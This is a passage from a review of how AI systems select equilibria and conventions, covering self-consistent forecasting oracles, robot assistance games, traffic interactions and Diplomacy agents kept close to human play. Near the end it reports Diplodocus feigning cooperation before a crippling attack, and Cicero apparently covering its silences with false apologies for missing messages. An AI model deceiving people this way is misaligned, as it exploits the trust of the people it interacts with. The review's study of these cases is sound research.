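Bengio and colleagues require training to treat futures alike if the initial beliefs don't distinguish between them, as with left and right here. A Predictor with the same symmetry must give forecasts at positions 3 and −3 that add up to 100 percent. This rules out steering toward 5, which needs 75 percent at both positions, but allows steering toward 0, which needs 25 percent at 3 and 75 percent at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behavior. Their paper contains no experiments and gives requirements rather than an algorithm for preparing the training data.

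### An answer that is a set

Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion it has in choosing a forecast. The proposed oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

Requiring only that the set contain the real chance, as it stands after people have read the set, is too weak. The set containing only 10 percent and the set containing only 90 percent both pass, so the forecaster still has to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 100 percent always passes.

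Heitzig's stronger condition starts from what readers may do with a set. They can narrow it down and act on any part of it as if that part had been the whole answer. Let f(C′) be the real chance after they act on the part C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

C contains exactly the results that acting on its subsets would produce, so the result is still in C however readers narrow the answer. One of these subsets is the empty set, which Heitzig interprets as a refusal to answer. Every strongly self-consistent answer the founder could get therefore includes 40 percent, the result of refusing.

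To find such a set, let F(C) collect the results of all the parts of C. Enlarging C keeps all of its existing parts, so it never removes anything from F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a map with this property has a least fixed point, meaning one that lies inside all the others. Heitzig wants the oracle to report this least fixed point.

In the proof, a set C is closed under reactions if F(C) lies inside C. The full range is one such set. Let M be the intersection of all such sets. Since M lies inside each of them, so does F(M), and therefore F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(M) is itself closed under reactions, so M lies inside F(M) and the two are equal. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this one doesn't need continuity, and it singles out a solution.

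### The founder's answer

In Heitzig's worked example, people react to the midpoint of the range they read, but ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the result toward 40 percent. The wider the range, the stronger the pull. The oracle can build its answer from nothing:

1. If it says nothing, the chance is 40 percent, so 40 goes into the set.
2. Announcing 40 would produce 31, so 31 goes in.
3. Announcing 31 alone would produce 23, and announcing 31 and 40 together would produce 27, so both go in.

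Further rounds fill in values down to 10. The finished set contains every value from 10 to about 26 percent, plus isolated values such as 27, 31 and 40. It leaves out 80 and 90 because the process starts at 40, below the tipping point, and never crosses it.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the founder, this set is the whole interval from 10 to 90 percent.

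A fractured set is awkward to report and can take a lot of computation to find. Each round considers every subset of the previous set, so the number of values can grow from 1 to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. Allowing only intervals as answers makes both problems easier. Heitzig proves that, under two assumptions, the least fixed point is then the interval between the baseline and the self-consistent forecast reached by applying the reaction repeatedly, starting from the baseline. First, the reaction to a single forecast must be continuous and must never fall as the forecast rises. Second, the reaction to an interval must lie within the span of reactions to the individual values in it.

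The pull toward 40 in the founder example violates the second assumption. Without it, the theorem applies and the answer is 10 to 40 percent. The program only has to follow the sequence 40, 31, 23, 17 and so on toward 10.

The stable forecast nearest the baseline may not be the one that repeated reaction leads to, so the interval should not run to the nearest one. For example, a baseline of 60 percent is closer to 90 percent than to 10 percent, but repeated reaction leads from 60 percent to 10 percent.

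### What the reader does with a range

Heitzig's formula for the example also gives the startup's real chance of success after each kind of answer:

| What the oracle announces | Real chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40%, the counterfactual forecast | 31% |
| 90%, if the startup's failure counts as the harm | 90% |
| 10%, if large investor losses count as the harm | 10% |
| The least fixed point, spanning 10 to 40% | 22% |
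| The even-handed answer, 10 to 90% | 41% |

The even-handed answer leaves the startup's chance of success almost exactly what it would be with no answer. It shows investors that success depends heavily on what they expect, which may be useful, but it gives them little help in deciding whether to invest. The least fixed point is more specific, but it nearly halves the startup's chance. Heitzig doesn't count such influence as a defect, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer, though the founder may still regret asking.

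Both rules are fixed in advance and leave the oracle nothing to select, but the designer's choice between them changes the startup's chance from 22 to 41 percent. Heitzig calls this choice "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which version should be standard.

The even-handed answer also leaves readers a choice. They can act on 90 percent alone, which would make 90 percent come true, or on 10 percent alone. The answer permits a founder to pass on only the top of the range to her investors. The formula also treats all readers as a single recipient who settles on one part of the answer. If one investor acts on 10 percent and another on 90, strong self-consistency doesn't guarantee that the result will be in the set.

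People can also influence the baseline. Under the interval theorem, a baseline of 79 percent gives an answer of 10 to 79, while a baseline of 81 gives 81 to 90. A founder who generates enough excitement before she consults the oracle can therefore get a much better answer. The baseline also depends on how people interpret silence, because investors who are used to getting forecasts may see a refusal as bad news. Using the baseline is also in tension with Heitzig's own objection to counterfactual questions, because one end of the interval is the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, a situation its readers are not in.

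Someone must also decide which sets the oracle may report. Suppose people reacted only to the highest number in the answer. The interval rule would still give 10 to 40 percent, but if all closed sets (those that include their own limit points) were allowed, the least fixed point would contain only 10 and the sequence 40, 31, 23, 17 and so on. Heitzig describes the family of sets as the rule's only parameter, and an auditor can at least see which family was chosen. Rounding intervals outward to two decimal places makes the computation finite and avoids false precision.

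Heitzig presents the method as a possible tie-breaker for Scientist AI. The Predictor would estimate the reaction to each hypothetical answer, and the Scaffold would search for the least fixed point. Training could then grade the Predictor on accuracy alone, as long as no training signal depended on which fixed point the search found. The method doesn't match Scientist AI exactly, because the Scaffold releases a single forecast rather than a set, as Heitzig's oracle does. Sets might also help the system decide whether to withhold an answer, because it could refer a case to someone else when only part of the estimated range of harm exceeds the limit.

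The most important unsolved problem in practice is how to estimate f. The rule needs the reaction to every part of every candidate answer, but we can observe only the reaction to the answer the oracle gives. All the other values come from the human model. If that model puts the tipping point at 35 percent when it is at 80, the process that starts from 40 will climb toward 90 instead of falling to 10. The oracle will then report a range of 40 to 90 percent, even though it has not chosen anything.

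## Assistants and robots that must share a convention with a person

In the project game, the AI and the person preferred different equilibria. An assistance game removes that conflict because the person and the robot share one reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer from the person's behavior how to help. They can still fail to coordinate.

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) give an example in which a person wants either a red or a blue object and can press a red or a blue button. The robot sees which button the person presses and fetches an object. Suppose both get a payoff of 1 if the robot fetches the object the person wants and 0 if it doesn't.

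| | Robot fetches the button's color | Robot fetches the other color |
|---|---|---|
| Person presses the color they want | 1 | 0 |
| Person presses the other color | 0 | 1 |

The matching code and the crossed code are both equilibria, and every request succeeds under either one. If the person uses one and the robot uses the other, every request fails. In a third equilibrium, the person presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons, so half of the requests fail if the person wants each object equally often.

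The selection rules can't choose between the two codes, which tie on payoff dominance and risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten's tie-breaking step and the logit branch both end at random play, so two players with identical interests would fail to coordinate half of the time.

The number of possible codes grows quickly as objects and buttons are added, reaching 120 with five of each. Two of those 120 codes picked at random agree on only one object on average, so the robot would do no better than guessing. Robots that train only with copies of themselves can settle on a code that no person would use.

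### Signals chosen to be understood

In the older approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Fisac and colleagues call this a literal interpretation. In their own solution the person is pedagogic, which means choosing actions partly for what they tell the robot, and the robot is pragmatic, which means expecting this. It combines three rules:

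1. The person picks an action by logit response to the team's expected reward, including the effect of the action on the robot's beliefs.
2. The robot updates its belief in each possible goal by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability that a person with that goal would have taken this action.
3. The robot takes the action with the highest expected reward under its new beliefs.

The two rules depend on each other, so the solution is a fixed point. A program can find it by working backward from the end of the task.

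In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. The person waits for a turn. A literal robot learns too little from this and helps with the wrong dish. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. With four possible recipes, the team cooked the right one this often:

| Person's rationality parameter | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
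|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The experiment had no human participants. The simulated person followed the same fixed point as the pragmatic robot, so the table measures the benefit of sharing a convention, not how likely a real person and a robot are to arrive at the same one.

In the button game, let p be the probability that the person presses the button matching the object they want, and suppose they care how strongly the robot believes they want that object. If both objects are equally likely, that belief is p after a matching press and 1 − p after the other press. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of the group that read a forecast before adopting a format, with p in place of the forecast, so the solutions are the same too. Below λ = 2, the only solution is random pressing, so no code can exist.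 Above it, each code has its own solution, so people who are consistent enough to support one code could equally well support its opposite.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not be unique. They expect people to converge on focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out, and most people would find the matching colors more natural. But they would do so because of the labels, which don't appear in the payoffs, so a robot needs separate knowledge of what people find natural. That can vary by place. American light switches are usually on when up, and British ones when down.

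### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which the robot can skip the search for a fixed point. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. The robot initially gives the wide shape a 20 percent probability.

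1. A person who ignores the robot places a block at the side if they want the wide shape. If they want the tall one, either position is fine, so they choose each half of the time.
2. A literal robot that sees a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. Nothing the person could have done would have produced the wide shape.
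3. A person who anticipates this robot, and knows that it sometimes errs, puts a block on top if they want the tall shape, because that leaves the robot less doubt. If they want the wide shape, they still choose the side.
4. A pragmatic robot expects the person in step 3, so it takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape.

They prove that stopping at step 4 gives an equilibrium that no other pair of strategies can beat, provided that the person moves first, the robot sees the move, and people with different goals choose different actions in step 3 without lowering the team's reward. The result holds only in the limit of perfect rationality. With their formulas and a literal robot whose λ is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 20 to 71 percent if the person's λ is 5. If the person's λ is 2, the belief reaches only 42 percent, and the robot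 still builds the tall shape.

The method still needs a convention, and it selects one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say in a footnote that the person in step 1 serves as the model of what is salient. This works well in the block game because blocks are useful in themselves. Under the opposite code, someone who wanted the wide shape would have to put a block where it doesn't belong.

In the button game, the buttons have no use except as signals, so the person in step 1 has no reason to prefer either one. The literal robot therefore learns nothing from a press, and neither does the pragmatic one. The algorithm would report that its conditions fail. If the designer's model of a person working alone included a slight preference for the matching button, the method would select the matching code. A slight preference for the other button would produce the crossed code. In the rational limit, any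 preference, however small, is enough, so the designer can choose the code by choosing which preference to include in the model.

The paper also mentions an objection from other researchers, that pragmatic robots may do badly if people aren't trying to signal. The block game shows how large this cost can be. Suppose 80 percent of people want the tall shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes errors in carrying out their strategy. The team then completes the right shape this often:

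| | People ignore the robot | People signal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot misreads people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. It does better overall only if more than half of the people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, however accurate its model is. That is true for people who know how the robot will interpret their actions, but their paper tests the method only by calculation, so it provides no evidence on how many people would know this.

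### Robots that teach their convention

A robot can also choose a convention and show it to the person. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) did this in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* with a robot arm that guesses which object people want as they steer it by joystick. Pointing straight at a notepad is ambiguous if another object is next to it, so the arm exaggerated its own movement to demonstrate a clearer input while still helping with the task.

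The experiment split 27 people into three groups, which learned by trial and error, from written instructions, or from the demonstrations. People who got the demonstrations were the most likely to finish the task with fewer inputs than average. Their advantage over the group with written instructions was significant in two of three object layouts, and also with a deliberately unintuitive code in which small left-and-right movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "fetch the soup can".

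Eight of the nine people who saw demonstrations adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel the robot's guidance. When the objects were in a new layout and the robot gave no help, all three groups' inputs were only 2 to 4 percent more informative than before, so people hardly generalized what they had learned.

In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the robot explained a joint strategy before play, using pictures, video or both. The analysis covered 43 people in a maze game and a navigation game. Explanations with pictures of key moments and short captions made the first round faster in both games, but gave no measurable advantage later, when people met a new partner that used a random strategy without announcing it. People who got no explanation tended to keep whichever strategy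 they happened to use first, so even an accidental choice by the robot in the first round could last.

### Inferring what people are already doing

People who pass a robot in a corridor or on a road have their own goals, so these encounters aren't assistance games, but they still need a convention. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that "I yield, you go" and "you yield, I go" can both be equilibria, and that choosing between them requires further assumptions about precedence, conventions or focal points. Software often makes this choice by accident. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), the order in which simulated cars pass depends on the parameters and the solver's initial trajectories. That may be acceptable in a simulator, which controls every car, but a real car's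 solver can't control whether the other driver follows the same order.

*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* assumes that the humans have already agreed on an equilibrium through cues too subtle for a robot to detect, and treats that equilibrium as a hidden state the robot must infer. The robot starts its solver from many random guesses, which lead to different equilibria. After each observation, it gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted people's movements well, and then plays its own part in the most likely one.

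With two players crossing paths, the solver found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing. With three players, it found eight. In six of these, the players cross one after another, in a different order each time. In the other two, everyone circles the middle in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and every player gets a higher payoff than in the first six. Payoff dominance would rule out those six but would not select between the two directions.

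In 100 simulations with three players, both the robot and the simulated humans around it had lower costs when the robot inferred the equilibrium than when it stuck to a randomly chosen one. The robot tracked 50 candidate solutions in real time. With five players it needed 150, and each planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about four and a half meters. More parallel computing would shorten each step.

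The simulated humans always followed an equilibrium from the same solver the robot used, so the robot's model of them was essentially correct. If real people used an equilibrium that none of the solver's initial guesses led to, the robot couldn't infer it. The method also doesn't cover cases where people haven't yet agreed on an equilibrium, which are common when one person meets one robot.

Bansal and colleagues address that case by giving the robot an initial estimate of how likely each equilibrium is. In their task, two simulated robot arms share a table, and each has to move its own block. The robot multiplies two probabilities for each equilibrium. The first comes from a social norm that the designer writes, here that the player with the shortest free path goes first. The second starts out uniform and shifts as the other player's movements suggest that it usually goes first or usually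 waits.

In 30 simulated trials with partners who were selfish, defensive or norm-following, the adaptive robot needed fewer emergency stops than a selfish robot or one that used only the norm, and it was slightly faster than both. A defensive robot was the safest but the slowest.

The order changed when six people controlled the other arm, and the adaptive robot had the most emergency stops. As people gained experience, stops became less frequent with the selfish and defensive robots but not with the adaptive one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people can easily learn to work around a robot whose behavior is fixed, while an adaptive robot keeps changing as they try to learn its behavior. The robot arm was also quicker than the people, which may have encouraged them to wait for the selfish robot. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result gives a reason not to test adaptive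 robots only on simulated people who don't learn.

### Choosing a side early

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports a larger experiment that separates the benefit of adapting from the benefit of being clear. In it, 45 people repeatedly met a robot head-on in a corridor two meters wide. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and participants rated the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

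| What the robot did | Conflict settled before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced the side on which the two were starting to pass | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Signaled the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| Signaled a side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Avoided collisions without signaling | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Signaled only which end of the corridor it was heading for | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

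The two robots that didn't signal a side left the choice to the person, and conflicts were settled only at the last moment. People passed these robots on the same side in 76 and 81 percent of encounters, so there was a focal point, but it didn't make people commit to a side early. The robot that chose its side at random went against this custom about half the time and still settled conflicts almost a second earlier than the robot that only avoided collisions.

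The robot that adapted to the person's likely side settled conflicts no earlier than the one that chose at random, and the difference in how smoothly people walked wasn't significant. But people rated the adapting robot more competent and less uncomfortable to be near, and some complained that the random robot didn't adapt to how they walked. When another 45 people did a listening test on their phones while walking, both adaptive robots still settled conflicts about a second or more earlier than the one without signals, but people's ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly.

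These results favor a robot that uses an early cue from the person to choose a convention and then makes its choice obvious. The experiment used a slow robot and one person at a time, so a mistaken first reading of the person was easy to correct. A faster robot would have less time to correct such a mistake.

### People who learn that pushing works

In an assistance game, a robot that lets the person choose the convention can't be exploited, because it has no interests separate from the person's. On a road, by contrast, whoever yields loses time. If people learn that a vehicle always stops for them, they can walk in front of it every time, and in a crowd it may never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

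Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that doesn't always yield. When it and a pedestrian are about to reach the same spot, the vehicle repeatedly chooses at random between slowing down and keeping its speed, with probabilities from a mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium treats both sides alike, whereas the other equilibria decide in advance who gives way. The strategy works only if the vehicle sometimes actually keeps going.

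In a single round, a vehicle with a wrong model of a pedestrian can yield so often that the pedestrian should always push ahead. Suppose the pedestrian loses 1 second by yielding, and a clash, in which neither side yields, is as bad for them as losing C seconds. The pedestrian is indifferent between yielding and pushing ahead if the vehicle pushes ahead with probability 1/C. If the vehicle's model sets C = 100, the vehicle therefore pushes ahead 1 percent of the time. If C is really 3, the pedestrian loses the equivalent of only 0.03 seconds on average by pushing ahead, compared with 1 second by yielding. Yielding would be better for them only if the vehicle pushed ahead more than a third of the time.

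Soni and Fox's controller assumed 100 seconds, but 3 seconds best fitted the pedestrians' behavior. Twenty-seven pedestrians made 20 crossings each, and together they won 57 percent of the conflicts. The low value may reflect the experimental conditions more than how pedestrians behave in real traffic. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and a safety operator on board could stop it at any time. The operator had to stop it three times. All three pedestrians said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the operator and wouldn't have been so aggressive without that protection.

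Keeping a vehicle's safety system secret won't prevent this, because people can discover the system by stepping out in front of the vehicle. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) points out that people's behavior changes as they learn from a robot's behavior, so an estimate of C from first encounters may soon be out of date. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat could be coming too close to people, which they also dislike, rather than hitting them. A designer who follows that suggestion has to decide how often the vehicle should make people uncomfortable so that they will sometimes let it pass.

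## Diplomacy agents kept close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, an AI has to share many conventions with six opponents who all want to beat it, whereas a robot in a corridor has to share only one convention with one person. Seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centers, and a player wins by holding 18. Every turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended position needs support from another unit, and the support works only if it names exactly the right move. As *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains, no player can win without help from others, so players form alliances, though they also break them. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

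If nobody wins, the players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centers each holds. A player with ten centers gets 51 percent if the other six players have four each. Seven equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

### Conventions learned without people

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. This works well in two-player games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected payoff, and a player who follows any of them can expect at least that much against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold when players also need to cooperate. For example, copies of one agent may learn that the western unit attacks and the eastern one supports it. They coordinate perfectly with each other but fail with a partner who expects the reverse.

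Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested both situations in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* with DORA, an agent that started from random play and saw no human games. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five leading players, including the top-ranked player on a popular Diplomacy website. It scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, which had learned from human games.

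| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA scored below the average of 14.3 percent against the human-like agents, but SearchBot did far worse at a table of DORAs, so DORA's low score wasn't just due to weak play. Each agent played well only among others with the same conventions. Even two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed were poor partners for each other. Knowing the rules, the objective and the training program therefore wouldn't have been enough to predict which conventions DORA would learn.

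Starting from human play helps, but self-play can gradually undo the benefit. Another agent in the same study started with networks trained on human games. It scored 36 percent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28 percent after 300,000.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a remedy that keeps human play in the objective throughout. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined it with self-play:

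1. A network learns from recorded human games how likely people are to take each action in each situation. This human model then stays fixed.
2. Each player's objective becomes its expected payoff minus α times a measure of how far its policy diverges from the human model.
3. On every turn, a search looks for an equilibrium of the game with these new objectives.
4. The agent plays many games against itself in this way, and learns from the results to evaluate positions and propose moves.

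The measure in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the human model gives it probability τ(a), the divergence is the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions the agent takes. It is zero if the agent copies the human model exactly, and very large if the agent often does things that people almost never do. The best policy under this objective satisfies

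π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(expected payoff of a / α)

This is a logit response that starts from human play instead of random play, with a rationality parameter of 1/α. A large α makes the agent imitate people, and a small one makes it maximize its payoff. (The papers write λ for this weight, although a large value has the opposite effect to a large rationality parameter.)

In the project game, suppose that in records of earlier projects 90 percent of players on both sides used the same format. With the penalty applied to both players, these are the formats on which they can settle:

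| Format that 90% used in the records | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | A or B |
| A | A | A or B | A or B |

At α = 1, the human model determines which equilibrium the players reach. When the records favor B, both players use B 99.8 percent of the time. When the records favor A and the payoffs are unchanged, the AI almost always uses A and the person uses it 96 percent of the time.

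If the penalty is too weak, there is again more than one equilibrium, and which one a program finds depends on where and how it searches. This happens when α falls below about 0.43 with records that favor B, and below about 0.71 with records that favor A. At α = 0.3, the players can settle on A even though 90 percent of the recorded players used B. The AI then always uses A, and the person uses it 76 percent of the time.

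As with λ, a designer can counteract α by rescaling the payoffs. When α = 0.5 and the records favor B, doubling the AI's scores makes A possible again.

The records also have to be one-sided, because the penalty can make an AI follow a convention that people already have but can't create one. At α = 1, both formats remain possible if between 36 and 72 percent of the recorded players used A. Raising α to 2 leaves a single solution for evenly split records, but it is the noisy one that the logit branch reaches at λ = 0.5, in which the formats clash in almost half of all projects.

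A strong penalty also preserves people's errors. When α = 5 and the records favor B, each player still uses A about 5 percent of the time, only because some recorded players did. Bakhtin and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2022 agent, Diplodocus, by varying α. The search models all players, including Diplodocus, as drawing their α from a range of values, and finds an equilibrium for that population. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own move with the lowest α in the range, so it comes close to maximizing its payoff, while the assumed attachment to human play still helps select the equilibrium.

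### The 2022 tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The researchers also tested the agents against other AI agents. They trained Diplodocus-High with a higher minimum α than Diplodocus-Low. BRBot learned an approximate best response to the human model, with no penalty on its own play.

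| Agent | Score among AI agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

A rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents ranked Diplodocus-High first, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games. The gap between DORA and the Diplodocus agents is large enough to show that a model of human play helps. The tournament is much weaker evidence that the penalty works better than simply exploiting the human model, since BRBot's score was within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues also say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than instructed.

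Diplodocus clearly outperformed BRBot in the games among AI agents, but five of the eight baseline agents used the same kind of penalized search as Diplodocus, which may have favored it.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, although one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". Another thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and failed to account for their desire for revenge.

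An agent that models people's conventions can also use them against people. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home centers. It then supported his units in ways that had no tactical purpose, which he read as an offer to cooperate. When he began to work with it and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

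### From board games to driving

Researchers soon turned to the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in words. Meta's Cicero played it successfully against people in 2022. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuned language model that outperformed Cicero using only 1.5 percent as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate.

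Researchers have also used the penalty in other tasks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a fixed human model to keep agents close to human conventions, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compared agents that differed only in the weight of the penalty.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to simulated cars. The cars got a reward for reaching their destination and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. With self-play alone, they drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. The researchers then added a penalty for diverging from a human model trained on 30 minutes of recorded driving. The share of test scenarios in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. With 30 hours of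 recordings, the share was 0.8 percent, so more data brought no clear improvement.

The cars left the road more often with the penalty, in 1.4 percent of scenarios instead of 0.6 percent. The other road users in these tests followed recorded paths and couldn't react, so the tests show that the car fits in with what drivers were already doing, but not how drivers would respond to it.

### An instruction that picks the convention

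Many tasks have no records of human play. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used a one-sentence instruction instead. They illustrate the method with a game called Say-Select. Alice can see which of five balls earn a point and which lose one, but Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks a ball or ends the game. Once he has picked a ball, picking it again loses a point.

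The natural convention is that Bob picks the ball Alice names and stops when she repeats a number. But any of 120 codes would work equally well, as with five buttons and five objects. Q-learning runs that differed only in their random seed learned different conventions. All of these conventions earned full points in self-play, but a person would have struggled to guess them.

Hu and Sadigh then instructed Bob to select the same number as his partner. A language model estimated how likely each action was under this instruction, and those estimates replaced the human model. All ten runs produced the natural convention. The language model was too weak to determine when Bob should stop, so he learned that from the rewards.

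They also tested the method with ten people in Hanabi, a game where players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. One instruction made color hints mean "play this card", and another gave that meaning to rank hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Agent trained with an instruction that the person didn't see | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
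| Agent trained with an instruction that the person read | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The instruction helped people only if they had read it. Making training predictable wasn't enough for agents to play well with people either. Agents trained from different seeds without an instruction scored almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves, at about 24 points, but people lost half of their games with them.

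In the project game, an instruction to use A would work like records of people using A. Whoever writes the instruction can choose the equilibrium with one sentence, but the people affected can read that sentence if the designer publishes it.

### Training algorithms as unannounced selection rules

An AI's developers may unknowingly select an equilibrium when they choose a training algorithm. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) compared several algorithms on two-player zero-sum games that have a range of equilibria. The calculations were exact and started from uniform random play, so the random seed had no effect.

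The R-NaD algorithm penalizes departures from a reference policy, which it regularly resets to its current policy. Diplodocus has a similar penalty, but R-NaD's first reference is random play instead of human play. Another algorithm, CFR+, uses an average of its past strategies. Leal ran R-NaD and CFR+ on 180 randomly generated games, and both converged on 162 of them. R-NaD always reached the equilibrium in which the players' choices were as random as possible, while CFR+ reached a less random one in 94 percent of the games.

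In Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, R-NaD's first player bluffed 18 percent of the time and CFR+'s bluffed 7 percent. When Leal changed R-NaD's initial reference policy, its rate varied between 8 and 18 percent. More computation doesn't necessarily remove such differences. In one game that Leal tested with up to 200,000 iterations, CFR+ moved slightly further from R-NaD's solution.

The choice of algorithm had little effect on payoffs in Leal's games, but it can matter much more in games whose equilibria differ in value. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt from 441 starting points. Under an ordinary learning rule, in which each agent improves its policy as if its partner's were fixed, 27.0 percent of the starting points led to hunting the stag together.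 The share rose to 42.6 percent with a correction for how each agent's current behavior would influence what its partner learned next, and to as much as 62.8 percent with a stronger correction. With neural networks in more complex tasks, the results were erratic and showed no reliable benefit.

Developers can turn the correction off once the agents are close to the intended equilibrium, and the agents then settle into an ordinary equilibrium of the original game. An auditor who examined only the payoffs and the finished agents would not detect the correction, so the audit would have to include the training code. Shcherbinin and colleagues leave open which equilibrium developers should aim for, since payoffs, fairness and robustness can conflict.

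### When the human model is a poor guide

An agent can learn habits that its developers don't want from a model of human play. Cicero's developers trained it not to send messages that contradicted its plans. According to Zijlstra, it often stayed silent before a move that would annoy an ally, then apologized on the next turn for not seeing the ally's message in time. He presumes it learned this excuse from human games, where people often use it after a silence. Allies frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating.

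The result also depends on whose behavior the model learned from. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained the agent in *No Press Diplomacy* on a dataset of more than 150,000 human games. Most tasks have far fewer records, and those may come from an unrepresentative source. Cornelisse and colleagues describe their 30 minutes of recordings as human driving, but they used only the self-driving car's path in each recording, because it was usually the best recorded. Their model therefore learned from one company's vehicles rather than a cross-section of drivers.

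Such records, like a prior taken from another company's data, can lead an AI to follow a convention that most of its partners don't use. In the project game at α = 1, an AI trained on records from an office where 80 percent of people used A will use A in an office where 80 percent use B, and about 80 percent of its first projects will fail.

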